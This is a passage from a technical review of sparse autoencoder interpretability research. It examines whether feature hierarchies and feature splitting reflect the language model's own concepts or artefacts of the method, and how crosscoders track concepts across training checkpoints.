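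The count of pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. Cao and colleagues prove that their gate and loss together push the parent's direction towards the child's concept, so the training favours a high score. The probe also learns from when the child latent fires rather than from independent labels for the concept. A pair can therefore pass even if it doesn't match a category that exists outside the dictionary.

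The matching-pursuit SAE of Costa, Fel and colleagues selects latents in sequence, without assigning them parents. It finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats this on the remainder. A broad latent could thus account for the general part and a perpendicular one for the detail. Cao and colleagues report that this method recovered a hierarchy in artificial data that Matryoshka SAEs failed to recover. In GPT-2 Small, however, they found that it had worse absorption and splitting than a TopK SAE, despite having the best reconstruction of all.

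The "short" example suggests why. If the dictionary contains both $p$ and the absorbing direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, their matches with $p+c$ are 1 and $\sqrt2$. The procedure picks the absorbing latent, which accounts for all of $p+c$, so it never selects the S latent.

### More than one parent

The latents for "the" in physics and "the" in algebra already showed that families in ordinary dictionaries don't form a tree. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, argue that a dictionary with one parent per latent must leave out real relations. Their adaptive graph SAE lets each latent have no parent, one or several, and it evaluates the whole set of parents at once. A set qualifies if

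- all its members usually fire when the child does;
- the sum of their contributions resembles the child's contribution, and does so better than rival sets;
- the child still reduces the reconstruction error once the parents have made their contributions.

The graph guides further training of the dictionary, and then the algorithm chooses every parent set again. These steps repeat until there is little change.

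Shen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 24 features, eight each with no parent, one parent and two parents. They prepared 32 false sets of parents, such as features merely correlated with the child, or grandparents in place of parents. The adaptive graph SAE recovered all 24 parent sets and rejected all 32 false ones. Tree SAE got only two of the eight single-parent sets right. An ordinary SAE recovered all 24 directions, so a dictionary can have the right features without information about how they are related.

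Even the method with the most flexible definition of a hierarchy left most latents outside it. In its dictionary of about 30,700 latents for Gemma-2-2B, 65 per cent had neither parents nor children. Of the 7,091 latents with a parent, 24 per cent had more than one.

One latent for appellants in court cases had three parents: appellate expressions, forms of the word "appeal", and terms for parties to a lawsuit. The three parents fired together on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired, and on only six others. The child therefore fires almost exactly where its parents overlap, and adding it reduced the remaining error by only about 6 per cent of the activations' total size. It is hard to distinguish from a latent produced by feature composition, such as the "blue square" latent.

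Shen and colleagues compared methods by checking samples of links on text not used to build the graphs. They tested whether the parents' firing still predicted the child's, whether the child still added something, and whether another language model rated the link sensible without being told which method produced it. The table gives the share of links that passed.

| Dictionary | Judged sensible (single-parent links) | Passed all three checks |
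|---|---|---|
| Adaptive graph SAE | 77% | 70% |
| Ordinary SAE, with the graph added afterwards | 69% | 41% |
| Matryoshka SAE, several parents allowed | 30% | 25% |
| Tree SAE | 23% | 19% |

The checks on prediction and on the child's contribution resemble the rules by which the adaptive graph SAE selects parents, so its lead on them is unsurprising. The language model's judgement is more independent of those rules, and by that measure the ordinary dictionary came close to the adaptive graph SAE. Nothing in the ordinary dictionary's training encouraged a hierarchy, yet a careful search found more sensible links in it than in the Matryoshka or Tree SAE. How researchers look for links seems to matter at least as much as how they train the dictionary.

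### Seven requirements, tested on images

Each of these teams used its own definition of a good hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, drew up a common list from earlier work on taxonomies and SAEs:

1. Each latent has a meaning that people can understand.
2. A child is more specific than its parent.
3. The children of one parent resemble one another.
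4. When a child fires, its parent fires too.
5. When both fire, the parent usually fires at least as strongly.
6. When a parent fires, at least one of its children often does.
7. A parent tends to fire more strongly when its children do.

They applied the list to images, not text. They trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,140 latents and 64 active at a time, on the internal representations of three image-processing models: CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used half a million captioned pictures to find links and another half million to evaluate them. A latent counted as a parent if it was active during at least 90 per cent of the child's activity, weighted by strength. This rule builds the fourth requirement into the graph. They measured how specific a latent was by how similar the pictures that activated it were to one another.

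The results for CLIP include two kinds of Matryoshka SAE. One nests dictionaries, as Bussmann and colleagues do. The other uses the whole dictionary each time but must reconstruct the activation with 64 active latents, with 128, and so on. Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE has a fixed structure of 361 parents with 16 children each.

| Type of SAE | Variance left unexplained | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or deeper |
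|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Separate groups with different sparsity penalties | 13.6% | 974 | 3 |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 (fixed) | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary TopK SAE did well on the second and third requirements, so its latents were suitable for building a sensible hierarchy. But its parents and children fired at inconsistent relative strengths, and parents often fired without any child. Nesting dictionaries, which had worked well for first letters, halved the number of latents in the hierarchy, and the children were no more specific than expected by chance. Nested sparsity gave the only deep hierarchy, with one branch running from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. Part of the depth may be repetition, since about 1,700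 of its latents shared more than half of their combined activity with a sibling.

Grandien and colleagues often found that the parent grew weaker as the child grew stronger, even when both fired. They call this soft absorption, and it occurred in every type of SAE for which they could build a graph. It resembles the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data.

Some failures on the list don't count against a hierarchy in the model. If an activation is $p+3c$, a perfect pair of latents fires at 1 for the parent and 3 for the child, which violates the fifth requirement. If the two strengths vary independently, they are uncorrelated, which violates the seventh as well. Negative correlations are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that the child latent encodes part of what the parent latent should encode.

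The broad pattern was similar for all three models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute it more to how the SAEs were trained than to the models' representations. They conclude that SAEs find features that can form meaningful but mostly shallow hierarchies, and that consistent hierarchical behaviour remains hard to establish. Applying the numbers to language models would require a separate test.

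### Would a hierarchy have appeared anyway?

A method built to return a hierarchy may return one whether or not the model has one. H-SAE is an example. Every latent has a place in its hierarchy, and parents and children reliably fire together, as the design requires. Yet its parents were usually more specific than their children. One parent responded to pictures of pollution and the environment, while its children had no clear connection to the subject. The pictures that most activated one of those children had no evident theme. If Grandien and colleagues had checked only whether parents and children fired together, H-SAE would have looked successful.

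Good reconstruction is poor evidence for the links in a learned hierarchy. The argument for using it is that if a model had no hierarchy, forcing one onto its activations should increase the error at the same number of active latents. Tree SAE showed no such increase in GPT-2 Small. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than ordinary ones in Bussmann and colleagues' main test and slightly better in Shen and colleagues' (68.0 against 66.8 per cent of variance explained). But H-SAE's meaningless hierarchy worsened reconstruction by only half a percentage point compared with TopK on CLIP, though by about six points on DINOv2. Matching pursuit reconstructed best on all three image models but found almost no hierarchy.

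Agreement with a taxonomy that people drew up independently would be more persuasive. Grandien and colleagues used the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to validate their measures, and their score correctly rated the child as more specific in 94 per cent of its links. They didn't compare the SAEs' hierarchies with it. Shen and colleagues' language-model judge comes closest to that comparison. Disagreement with a human taxonomy would be hard to interpret in any case. In CLIP, a latent for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it, probably because CLIP learned from captions as well as pictures. A human taxonomy wouldn't group these together, but CLIP may well do so.

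Researchers have tested the causal effects of single latents more thoroughly than those of the links between latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which two concepts, such as profession and gender, were confounded, then removed the latents for the unwanted concept. Matryoshka SAEs separated the two concepts better than ordinary SAEs, but the test measured the classifiers' answers, not the language model's.

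Shen and colleagues intervened on the language model itself, using the leading latent for each of 26 first letters. Removing the latent changed the target's score by 3.91 on average for their SAE and 3.23 for an ordinary one, while adding it changed the score by 4.79 and 4.22 respectively. Random directions of the same length changed it by at most 0.14. This is good evidence that the model uses what the coarse latents represent, but it doesn't show whether "dog" is a parent of "collie". Testing that would require applying the subtraction test described earlier for base64 to the dog latent, on text about collies. None of these five papers reports doing this.

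The controls are also incomplete. Grandien and colleagues compared their scores with those of randomly chosen images and links. They also found that the size of the hierarchies hardly changed when they retrained the SAEs, though a stable size doesn't mean that the same links came back. The test with 32 false parent sets shows that the adaptive graph SAE can reject false parents, but the data in that test did contain a hierarchy. The papers don't report running the whole procedure on a language model with random weights, or on artificial activations with no hierarchy. If a method found as many sensible links in either case as in a trained model, the hierarchy would come from the method rather than the model.

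## Does splitting come from the model or from the method?

Anyone who takes feature splitting as evidence about how learners change their concepts relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Larger dictionaries contain latents for finer concepts.
2. The model itself has those finer concepts.
3. A larger dictionary stands in for a more capable learner.
4. So more capable learners add finer concepts under the ones they already have.

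It is well established that larger dictionaries contain finer latents, which researchers have found for both a one-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet. However, many of the added latents, such as the one for "make sure", did not split from a coarser latent. The steps from the observation of finer latents to the conclusion are much harder to defend.

### A larger dictionary is not a more capable learner

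Training a larger dictionary doesn't change the language model's weights. Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of 768 and 98,304 latents to study the same model, GPT-2 Small. A larger dictionary can show more detail in the model, but comparing it with a smaller one doesn't show how the model's concepts developed during training.

Researchers usually train each dictionary size separately from a random start, so the larger dictionary never contained the smaller one's latents and can't have kept or lost them. A learner, by contrast, has a single set of weights that training keeps adjusting, and its predictions get worse if it loses a concept they rely on. Ordinary language-model training also has no counterpart to the sparsity penalty that stops broad latents from activating.

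Repairing the premise would require showing that concepts get latents, as a dictionary grows, in the same order as a learner acquires them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) give some reason to expect this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where they treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents among features. If every feature is simply present or absent, the best dictionary of $N$ latents has one for each of the $N$ most common features. They point out that this mirrors the "quanta" model of why larger neural networks perform better, in which a network acquires discrete abilities, the most frequently needed ones first. If both theories hold, rare concepts come late both as a dictionary grows and as a network acquires abilities.

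A test could take many concepts, such as the London boroughs, and record the smallest dictionary that has a latent for each. Probes could then find the earliest checkpoint, or the smallest model, from which each concept can be read. But even if the concepts appeared in the same order in both cases, that would only tell us about how new concepts arrive. The argument also draws a conclusion about old concepts, which holds only if the learner loses a coarse concept when the dictionary loses a coarse latent. The first-letter results in Gemma are evidence against that. Whether the "starts with S" latent fires on "short" depends on how researchers trained the SAE, while the model is unchanged and still uses the letter.

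### Four explanations of a split

It could still be true that the finer latents are concepts of the one model under study. Suppose a latent for mathematics gives way to latents for algebra and geometry. There are four main explanations:

- The finest latents are the true features. The model has separate features for algebra and geometry, with similar directions, and a small dictionary has no room for both. Leask and colleagues credit Bricken and colleagues with the conjecture that a large enough dictionary might find a model's true features.
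- The coarse latents are the true features. The model has one feature for mathematics, and the SAE divides its cases because doing so lowers the loss.
- Finer latents are compositions. The model has features that cross one another, like colour and shape, and the larger dictionary has a latent for each common combination.
- The model holds a continuous range, or *manifold*, such as a circle. Any dictionary has to cut it into pieces, and the cuts have no significance for the model.

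These explanations lead to different expectations, some of which researchers have tested.

| Explanation | As the dictionary grows | With a different random start | Sibling latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest latents are true | Splitting stops when every feature has a latent | The same latents return | Seldom fire together, because similar directions interfere |
| Coarse latents are true | Splitting continues but adds nothing to the account of the model's output | Coarse latents return and finer ones vary | Seldom fire together, because the loss discourages it |
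| Compositions | Splitting continues until every common combination has a latent | The same parts return, perhaps in other combinations | "Blue square" and "blue circle" exclude each other, though "blue" and "square" occur together |
| Manifold | Splitting continues until smaller pieces no longer lower the loss | The same region returns with different cuts | Neighbours fire together near their boundary, and distant pieces don't |

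### Why sibling latents seldom fire together

Checking whether sibling latents fire together looks like a good way to tell kinds from components. If latents for algebra and geometry never fire on the same token, they seem to represent two kinds of mathematics. If they fired together in every proportion, they would seem more like components, as red and green light are components of a colour. In the astrophysics families that O'Neill and colleagues found, siblings seldom fired together, so they look like kinds.

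A small model from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, shows why this proves little. Let two features, A and B, occur with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and together with probability $p_{AB}$. A dictionary with one latent for each has on average $p_A+p_B$ latents active. A dictionary with three latents, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both", reconstructs equally well and has

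$$p_A+p_B-p_{AB}$$

latents active, which is always fewer. Its three latents never fire together. An SAE with room to spare can therefore turn any two features that sometimes coincide into latents that exclude each other, even if the features have nothing to do with one another. Exclusion in the astrophysics families fits every explanation except perhaps the manifold.

Siblings that fire together are more informative. Suppose seven latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. Two neighbouring latents can together reconstruct a point midway between them exactly, but using only one leaves a squared error of at least 0.19. Unless the sparsity penalty is severe, both should therefore fire on inputs near that midpoint.

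### Description length as a rule for useful splits

If counting active latents always favours splitting, perhaps researchers should use a different measure. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose description length, the number of bits needed to send the latents' activity to someone who already has the decoder. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the model's activations equally well, they prefer the one with the shortest description.

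Take A and B again, each present on 10 per cent of inputs, and ignore how strongly they fire. With two latents, the cost is $2H(0.1)\approx 0.938$ bits per input. With three, it is

$$2H(0.1-p_{AB})+H(p_{AB}).$$

If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1 per cent of inputs and the three-latent dictionary uses 0.954 bits, so the split isn't worthwhile. If they occur together on 5 per cent, the dictionary uses 0.859 bits and the split is worthwhile. The threshold is about 2.5 per cent, or two and a half times the rate expected by chance. A combined latent for "blue square" is therefore useful only if blue things are square unusually often.

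The rule also sets a limit to splitting. For a dictionary of $D$ latents, the description of one token needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits, where $L_0$ is the number of active latents and $B$ the number of bits used for each one's strength. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and $B=7$, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the cost of that at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied by $B$ where their formula adds it. The formula gives about 2,000 bits. The extreme dictionary still loses to the ordinary one, although the comparison favours the ordinary SAE a little because its reconstruction is imperfect.

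They tried the rule on SAEs with the same reconstruction error, trained on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits from the training set, and the densest had latents that resembled small fragments of digits. The shortest description came from latents for pen strokes, which many digits share.

Description length can also favour keeping a coarse concept. Suppose 20 per cent of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. A flat SAE would have latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which take 0.938 bits per input to encode. A hierarchical code that records whether there is an animal and, if there is, whether it is a bird takes 0.922. The hierarchical code is always shorter because it doesn't allow for the impossible case in which both flat latents fire, but here the difference is less than 2 per cent.

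The bit count measures the length of a description, and a low count gives a researcher a reason to make a split. But a language model could represent "blue square" separately even where a shorter description would leave it out.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). If SAEs found canonical units, it would be hard to deny that the finest latents are the model's own features. The stitching experiments already showed that small dictionaries are incomplete.

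To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It reconstructs each direction, as an ordinary SAE reconstructs an activation, using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, words beginning with R, and references to Ireland. Those for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

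The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than would be expected by chance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5 per cent of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and training could raise that figure only modestly.

To check that the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20 per cent. But the four wrong answers described random latents. The distinction that matters for a split is between Einstein and other physicists, which is much harder to make than one between Einstein and unrelated topics.

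Decomposition alone doesn't favour composition over ordinary kinds. If a collie latent points along $p+2e$, where $p$ is the direction for dogs, it too has a general part and a remainder. Composition differs because its parts recur in other concepts, as "square" does in "red square", while whatever is peculiar to collies occurs nowhere else. Each meta-latent in the experiment contributed to about 85 latents on average, so the parts it found were shared, as composition requires. But the meta-SAE had too few meta-latents to represent anything peculiar to one latent. Some of the 45 per cent of variance it left unexplained may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists.

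The meta-latents also closely resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of 3,072. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents with the nearest directions from that dictionary and retrained just the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. The small dictionary's directions therefore remain as components of the large dictionary's latents. This is good evidence that coarse structure remains in a finer description of GPT-2, even where no single latent represents it. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

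### Does splitting ever stop?

If the finest latents are the true features, splitting should end once a dictionary has room for all of them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked for this stopping point in small networks with 64 hidden neurons. Each network had to learn three tasks, each of which was to report whether four bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Tasks this simple limit how many meaningful features the networks could have.

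They didn't count latents directly. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of all activity, their number of effective features is

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .$$

Four equally active latents give $F=4$. If one of the four accounts for 97 per cent of the activity and the others for 1 per cent each, $F$ is only about 1.2, so the measure gives little weight to latents that rarely fire.

Bereska and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents. With an L1 weight of 0.1 or more, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising throughout this range. They attribute the rise to the SAE dividing single features into spurious pieces. At a weight of 10, the SAE suppressed the features altogether.

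A stronger penalty stops splitting, even though sparsity pressure also causes absorption, because encoding a small variation would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. With a weak penalty, even a slight difference between two activations can get its own latent. The level at which the count stops rising therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of penalty, and Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing counts only between networks measured in the same way.

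The GPT-2 dictionaries show no such limit, as their reconstruction error was still falling between 49,152 and 98,304 latents. Either the model has more features than that, or it has structure that larger dictionaries can keep dividing.

Michaud and colleagues work out what happens if some features are manifolds. Let feature $i$ occur with frequency $p_i$ and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss on it when the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. The best dictionary minimises

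$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N .$$

If a feature is either present or absent, the first latent removes all the avoidable loss and a second adds nothing, so the feature never splits. In the model, each latent is assumed to serve only one feature, which rules out composition and absorption. For a circular feature, the loss falls gradually as latents are added. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss could keep falling until dozens of latents shared the circle, each covering a smaller arc.

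A common manifold can therefore take latents that would otherwise go to rarer features. Suppose feature frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta<\alpha$, the number of features that have any latent grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a dictionary 16 times as large covers only 8 times as many features. In one simulation, where a single manifold competed with a long list of ordinary features, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

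Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of manifolds in language models. They also found that when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs didn't divide the circle into ever smaller arcs, and the loss soon stopped falling. Features in real models may well vary in strength in this way, which is a reason to doubt that real SAEs would keep dividing a manifold. Leask and colleagues do cite earlier evidence of a manifold in GPT-2, where a cluster of latents together reconstructs the names of weekdays as a cycle, but this example doesn't show that manifolds cause most splits.

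### Do the same latents come back?

If a model has one correct list of features, an SAE should find that list whatever its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets those weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

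Two SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42 per cent of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30 per cent. Overlap rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew, whereas it would be expected to rise if large dictionaries converged on the true features. SAEs with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which may help explain why nearly all latents had counterparts in Leask and colleagues' smaller L1 dictionaries.

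After nine runs, about 35 per cent of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero. One possible defence of the finest latents is that the model has far more features than either dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection. Additional runs should then gradually turn up counterparts for the unmatched latents, so the defence fits this trend only if the number of features is enormous.

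Some latents that appeared in only one run had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. The first looks like a typical product of splitting. But if another run of the same size doesn't produce it, finding it in one run doesn't show that the model divides legal citations in just that way.

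Two runs placing their latents at different angles around the same circle would not explain this much disagreement. If each run has four or more evenly spaced latents on the circle, every latent lies within 45 degrees of one in the other run, so their decoder similarity is at least 0.707, which passes the threshold. The disagreement would have to come from regions with more dimensions, or from something other than manifolds.

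Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for such regions in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many models, dictionary sizes and types of SAE, they estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. Stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect individually and fired mostly on rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters. Using artificial data, they also showed that SAEs can recover the space a multi-dimensional feature occupies but divide it into different latents each time. In such cases, the unstable latents describe a real part of the model but divide it arbitrarily.

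Researchers can also use artificial data to check for splits that correspond to nothing in the data. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, packed 256 known features into 64 dimensions, with up to about eight present at a time, and trained 200 L1 SAEs under ten settings. All of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all 256 features. Even in the best setting, only 3.6 per cent of the features had their own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95. A further 3,300 runs with a faster training procedure did essentially no better.

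When the dictionary had 512 latents, twice the number of true features, 5 of 20 runs contained at least two latents pointing almost exactly along the same feature. No finer features existed, so these splits came from training alone. Plascencia used a plain SAE without later improvements, and the data combined more features at once than many toy experiments do. In an easier setting, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four independent features. The experiment shows that good reconstruction can't rule out that most splits in language models are artefacts, but given these limits, it doesn't show that most of them are.

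### Structure in the text and structure the model uses

Even latents that appear in every run may reflect the text more than the model. Physics papers and novels use "the" before different words, so the activations for "the" will differ between them in almost any network that mixes a token with its neighbours. Repeating the analysis on a model with the same architecture but random weights would isolate the effect of training.

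As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. This preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys the arrangement that training produced. Many latents of the shuffled model fired on a single token, and they found no convincing interpretation for most of the rest. The trained model's latents for "the" in text from particular fields therefore seem to depend on what the model had learned.

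Automated interpretability scores like those Peter and Søgaard used are less reassuring. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) state their finding in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The two findings may be compatible because a latent for a single token is very easy to describe and predict, so it can score highly without reflecting anything that training created. For splitting, the useful comparison would be between families of latents in trained and random models, to see whether "the" also divides by subject in a random model, and into as many pieces.

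Another approach is to train the SAE on what the model does with its activations. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) did this by replacing an activation in GPT-2 Small with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Training penalised changes in the model's predictions, along with the usual penalty on active latents. A second version also penalised changes in the activations of later layers. The table compares three SAEs for the same layer, chosen because they did similar damage to the model's predictions.

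| What the SAE learns to preserve | Latents active per token | Live latents | Rise in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An ordinary SAE thus needed many more latents to support the model's predictions equally well. As a rough indication of splitting, Braun and colleagues also measured how similar each decoder direction was to its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average similarity was 0.166 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the one trained on predictions alone, and 0.04 higher than in the one that also preserved later activations.

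The smaller difference is the fairer estimate. The SAE trained on predictions alone produced very different activations in later layers, and its latents changed from seed to seed, so it may have reached the right predictions through computations that GPT-2 doesn't normally perform. The SAE that preserved later activations had neither problem. Nearest-neighbour similarity is also only a proxy, and among dictionaries of the same type, those with fewer live latents tended to have latents that were closer to their nearest neighbours. Still, the result supports Braun and colleagues' view that ordinary SAEs pick up structure in the data that matters little to the model's predictions. Some finer latents probably reflect this structure, but the 15,000 live latents that remained are too many for it to explain all of them.

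### What a split establishes about one model

No single explanation fits every family. The weekday cycle is a manifold, Einstein's latent is at least partly a composition, and Plascencia's duplicates are artefacts. The digit latent's effect on predictions suggests that the finer base64 latents may follow distinctions the model itself makes.

A split by itself shows only that a larger dictionary can describe the same activations with narrower latents. If those latents reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with other random seeds, and have no equivalent when it is trained on a model with shuffled weights, the model probably learned the distinction between them. Showing that the model uses the distinction still requires an intervention. The coarse concept has to be tested separately, whether or not the larger dictionary still has a latent for it.

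## When the model itself learns more, do its earlier concepts stay?

Training changes a language model's weights, so the model can keep or lose concepts it learned earlier. Some developers of open models have published *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training. Each model in the Pythia family has 154 of them, so researchers can look for a concept in an early checkpoint and again in later ones.

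Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model can differ in most of their latents. So if researchers train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and then match the latents, a low match rate is no evidence that the model has lost anything. For this reason, *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how a model's output weights develop, fits one dictionary to all checkpoints at once. It adapts the *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024.

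### How a crosscoder compares checkpoints

A crosscoder is an SAE for several models, or for several checkpoints of one model. For each token, it takes the activation from every checkpoint and computes a single strength for each latent. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation from these strengths, using a separate set of decoder directions for each checkpoint. If $x^c$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$, then

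$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_i^c\cdot x^c+b_i\Big),\qquad \hat x^c=b^c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^c,$$

and training minimises

$$\sum_c\lVert x^c-\hat x^c\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^c\rVert_2 .$$

The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its direction at each checkpoint. If a latent doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, training can avoid the penalty there by shrinking that direction to zero. Researchers therefore read the length as a measure of how strongly the latent is present. For two checkpoints they compute

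$$\frac{\lVert d_i^2\rVert}{\lVert d_i^1\rVert+\lVert d_i^2\rVert},$$

which is near 0 for a latent specific to the first checkpoint, near 1 for a latent specific to the second, and near ½ for a shared one.

A shared latent may point in different directions at the two checkpoints, because only its firing pattern has to match. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after alignment training and divides shared latents into those that preserve, amplify, weaken or redirect the original direction.

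### From word endings to parts of speech

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how models learn subject–verb agreement. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. Their crosscoders had 16,384 latents and covered the middle layer.

They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and in the similarity of activations. Pythia-1B scored about 50 per cent on agreement, which is chance level, after 128 million tokens of training. By 4 billion tokens it scored above 90 per cent, and stayed there up to 286 billion. Their main comparison used the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

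Most latents have nothing to do with agreement, so the researchers measured each latent's *indirect effect*. This is how far the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, in log probability, falls when the latent is set to zero. They estimated it from gradients and then divided each latent's effect at one checkpoint by its total across all three:

$$\frac{\big(|\mathrm{IE}^1|,\;|\mathrm{IE}^2|,\;|\mathrm{IE}^3|\big)}{|\mathrm{IE}^1|+|\mathrm{IE}^2|+|\mathrm{IE}^3|}.$$

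A latent with the values (1, 0, 0) mattered only at the first checkpoint. The table gives some of their examples from Pythia-1B.

| What the latent detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
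| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for grammatical classes gained influence, while token-specific detectors and latents the researchers couldn't interpret lost it. The checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens shared most of their influential latents, but each also had some of its own. The model therefore kept reorganising how it handled agreement long after its accuracy had levelled off.

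BLOOM changed in a similar way across languages. After 6 billion tokens of training, for example, it had a main-verb detector that worked only in English. Later checkpoints relied more on latents that worked in several languages. For number agreement, the languages shared more of their ten most influential latents at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer than the languages written in Latin script.

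These changes run from narrow to general, the reverse of feature splitting. As Pythia learned more, a detector for a whole class of nouns replaced detectors for single endings. This counts against using a larger dictionary as a stand-in for a more capable model, at least for the latents that matter to agreement in these models.

The evidence that the older concepts disappeared is weaker. An ending such as "-ans" is a rough sign of a plural, and a model with a good detector for plural nouns may no longer need it to choose a verb. But it may still use the ending for other purposes, such as spelling. The effect measure captures how much the model uses a concept on one family of tasks, so a low value doesn't show that the model no longer represents the concept.

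### Which latents last

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed latents that were not selected for a task through a much longer series of checkpoints. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random initial weights at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000.

They found two main kinds of latent. Some exist from the start, when the weights are still random, and slowly fade. When inspected in a GPT-2 model, latents of this kind mostly carried information about single tokens. Others begin to form around training step 1,000. Most of these had a direction of substantial length at more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

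Exceeding 60 per cent is harder than it sounds, because Ge and colleagues took 20 of their 32 checkpoints from the first 9,000 steps, including 11 from before step 1,000. A latent that first appears at step 1,000 and lasts until the end is present at 21 checkpoints, or 66 per cent, so it can be absent from only one of those and still exceed 60 per cent. A latent that first appears at step 3,000 can reach only 59 per cent even if it never vanishes. Most of the latents that formed during training therefore seem to have formed early and lasted almost to the end.

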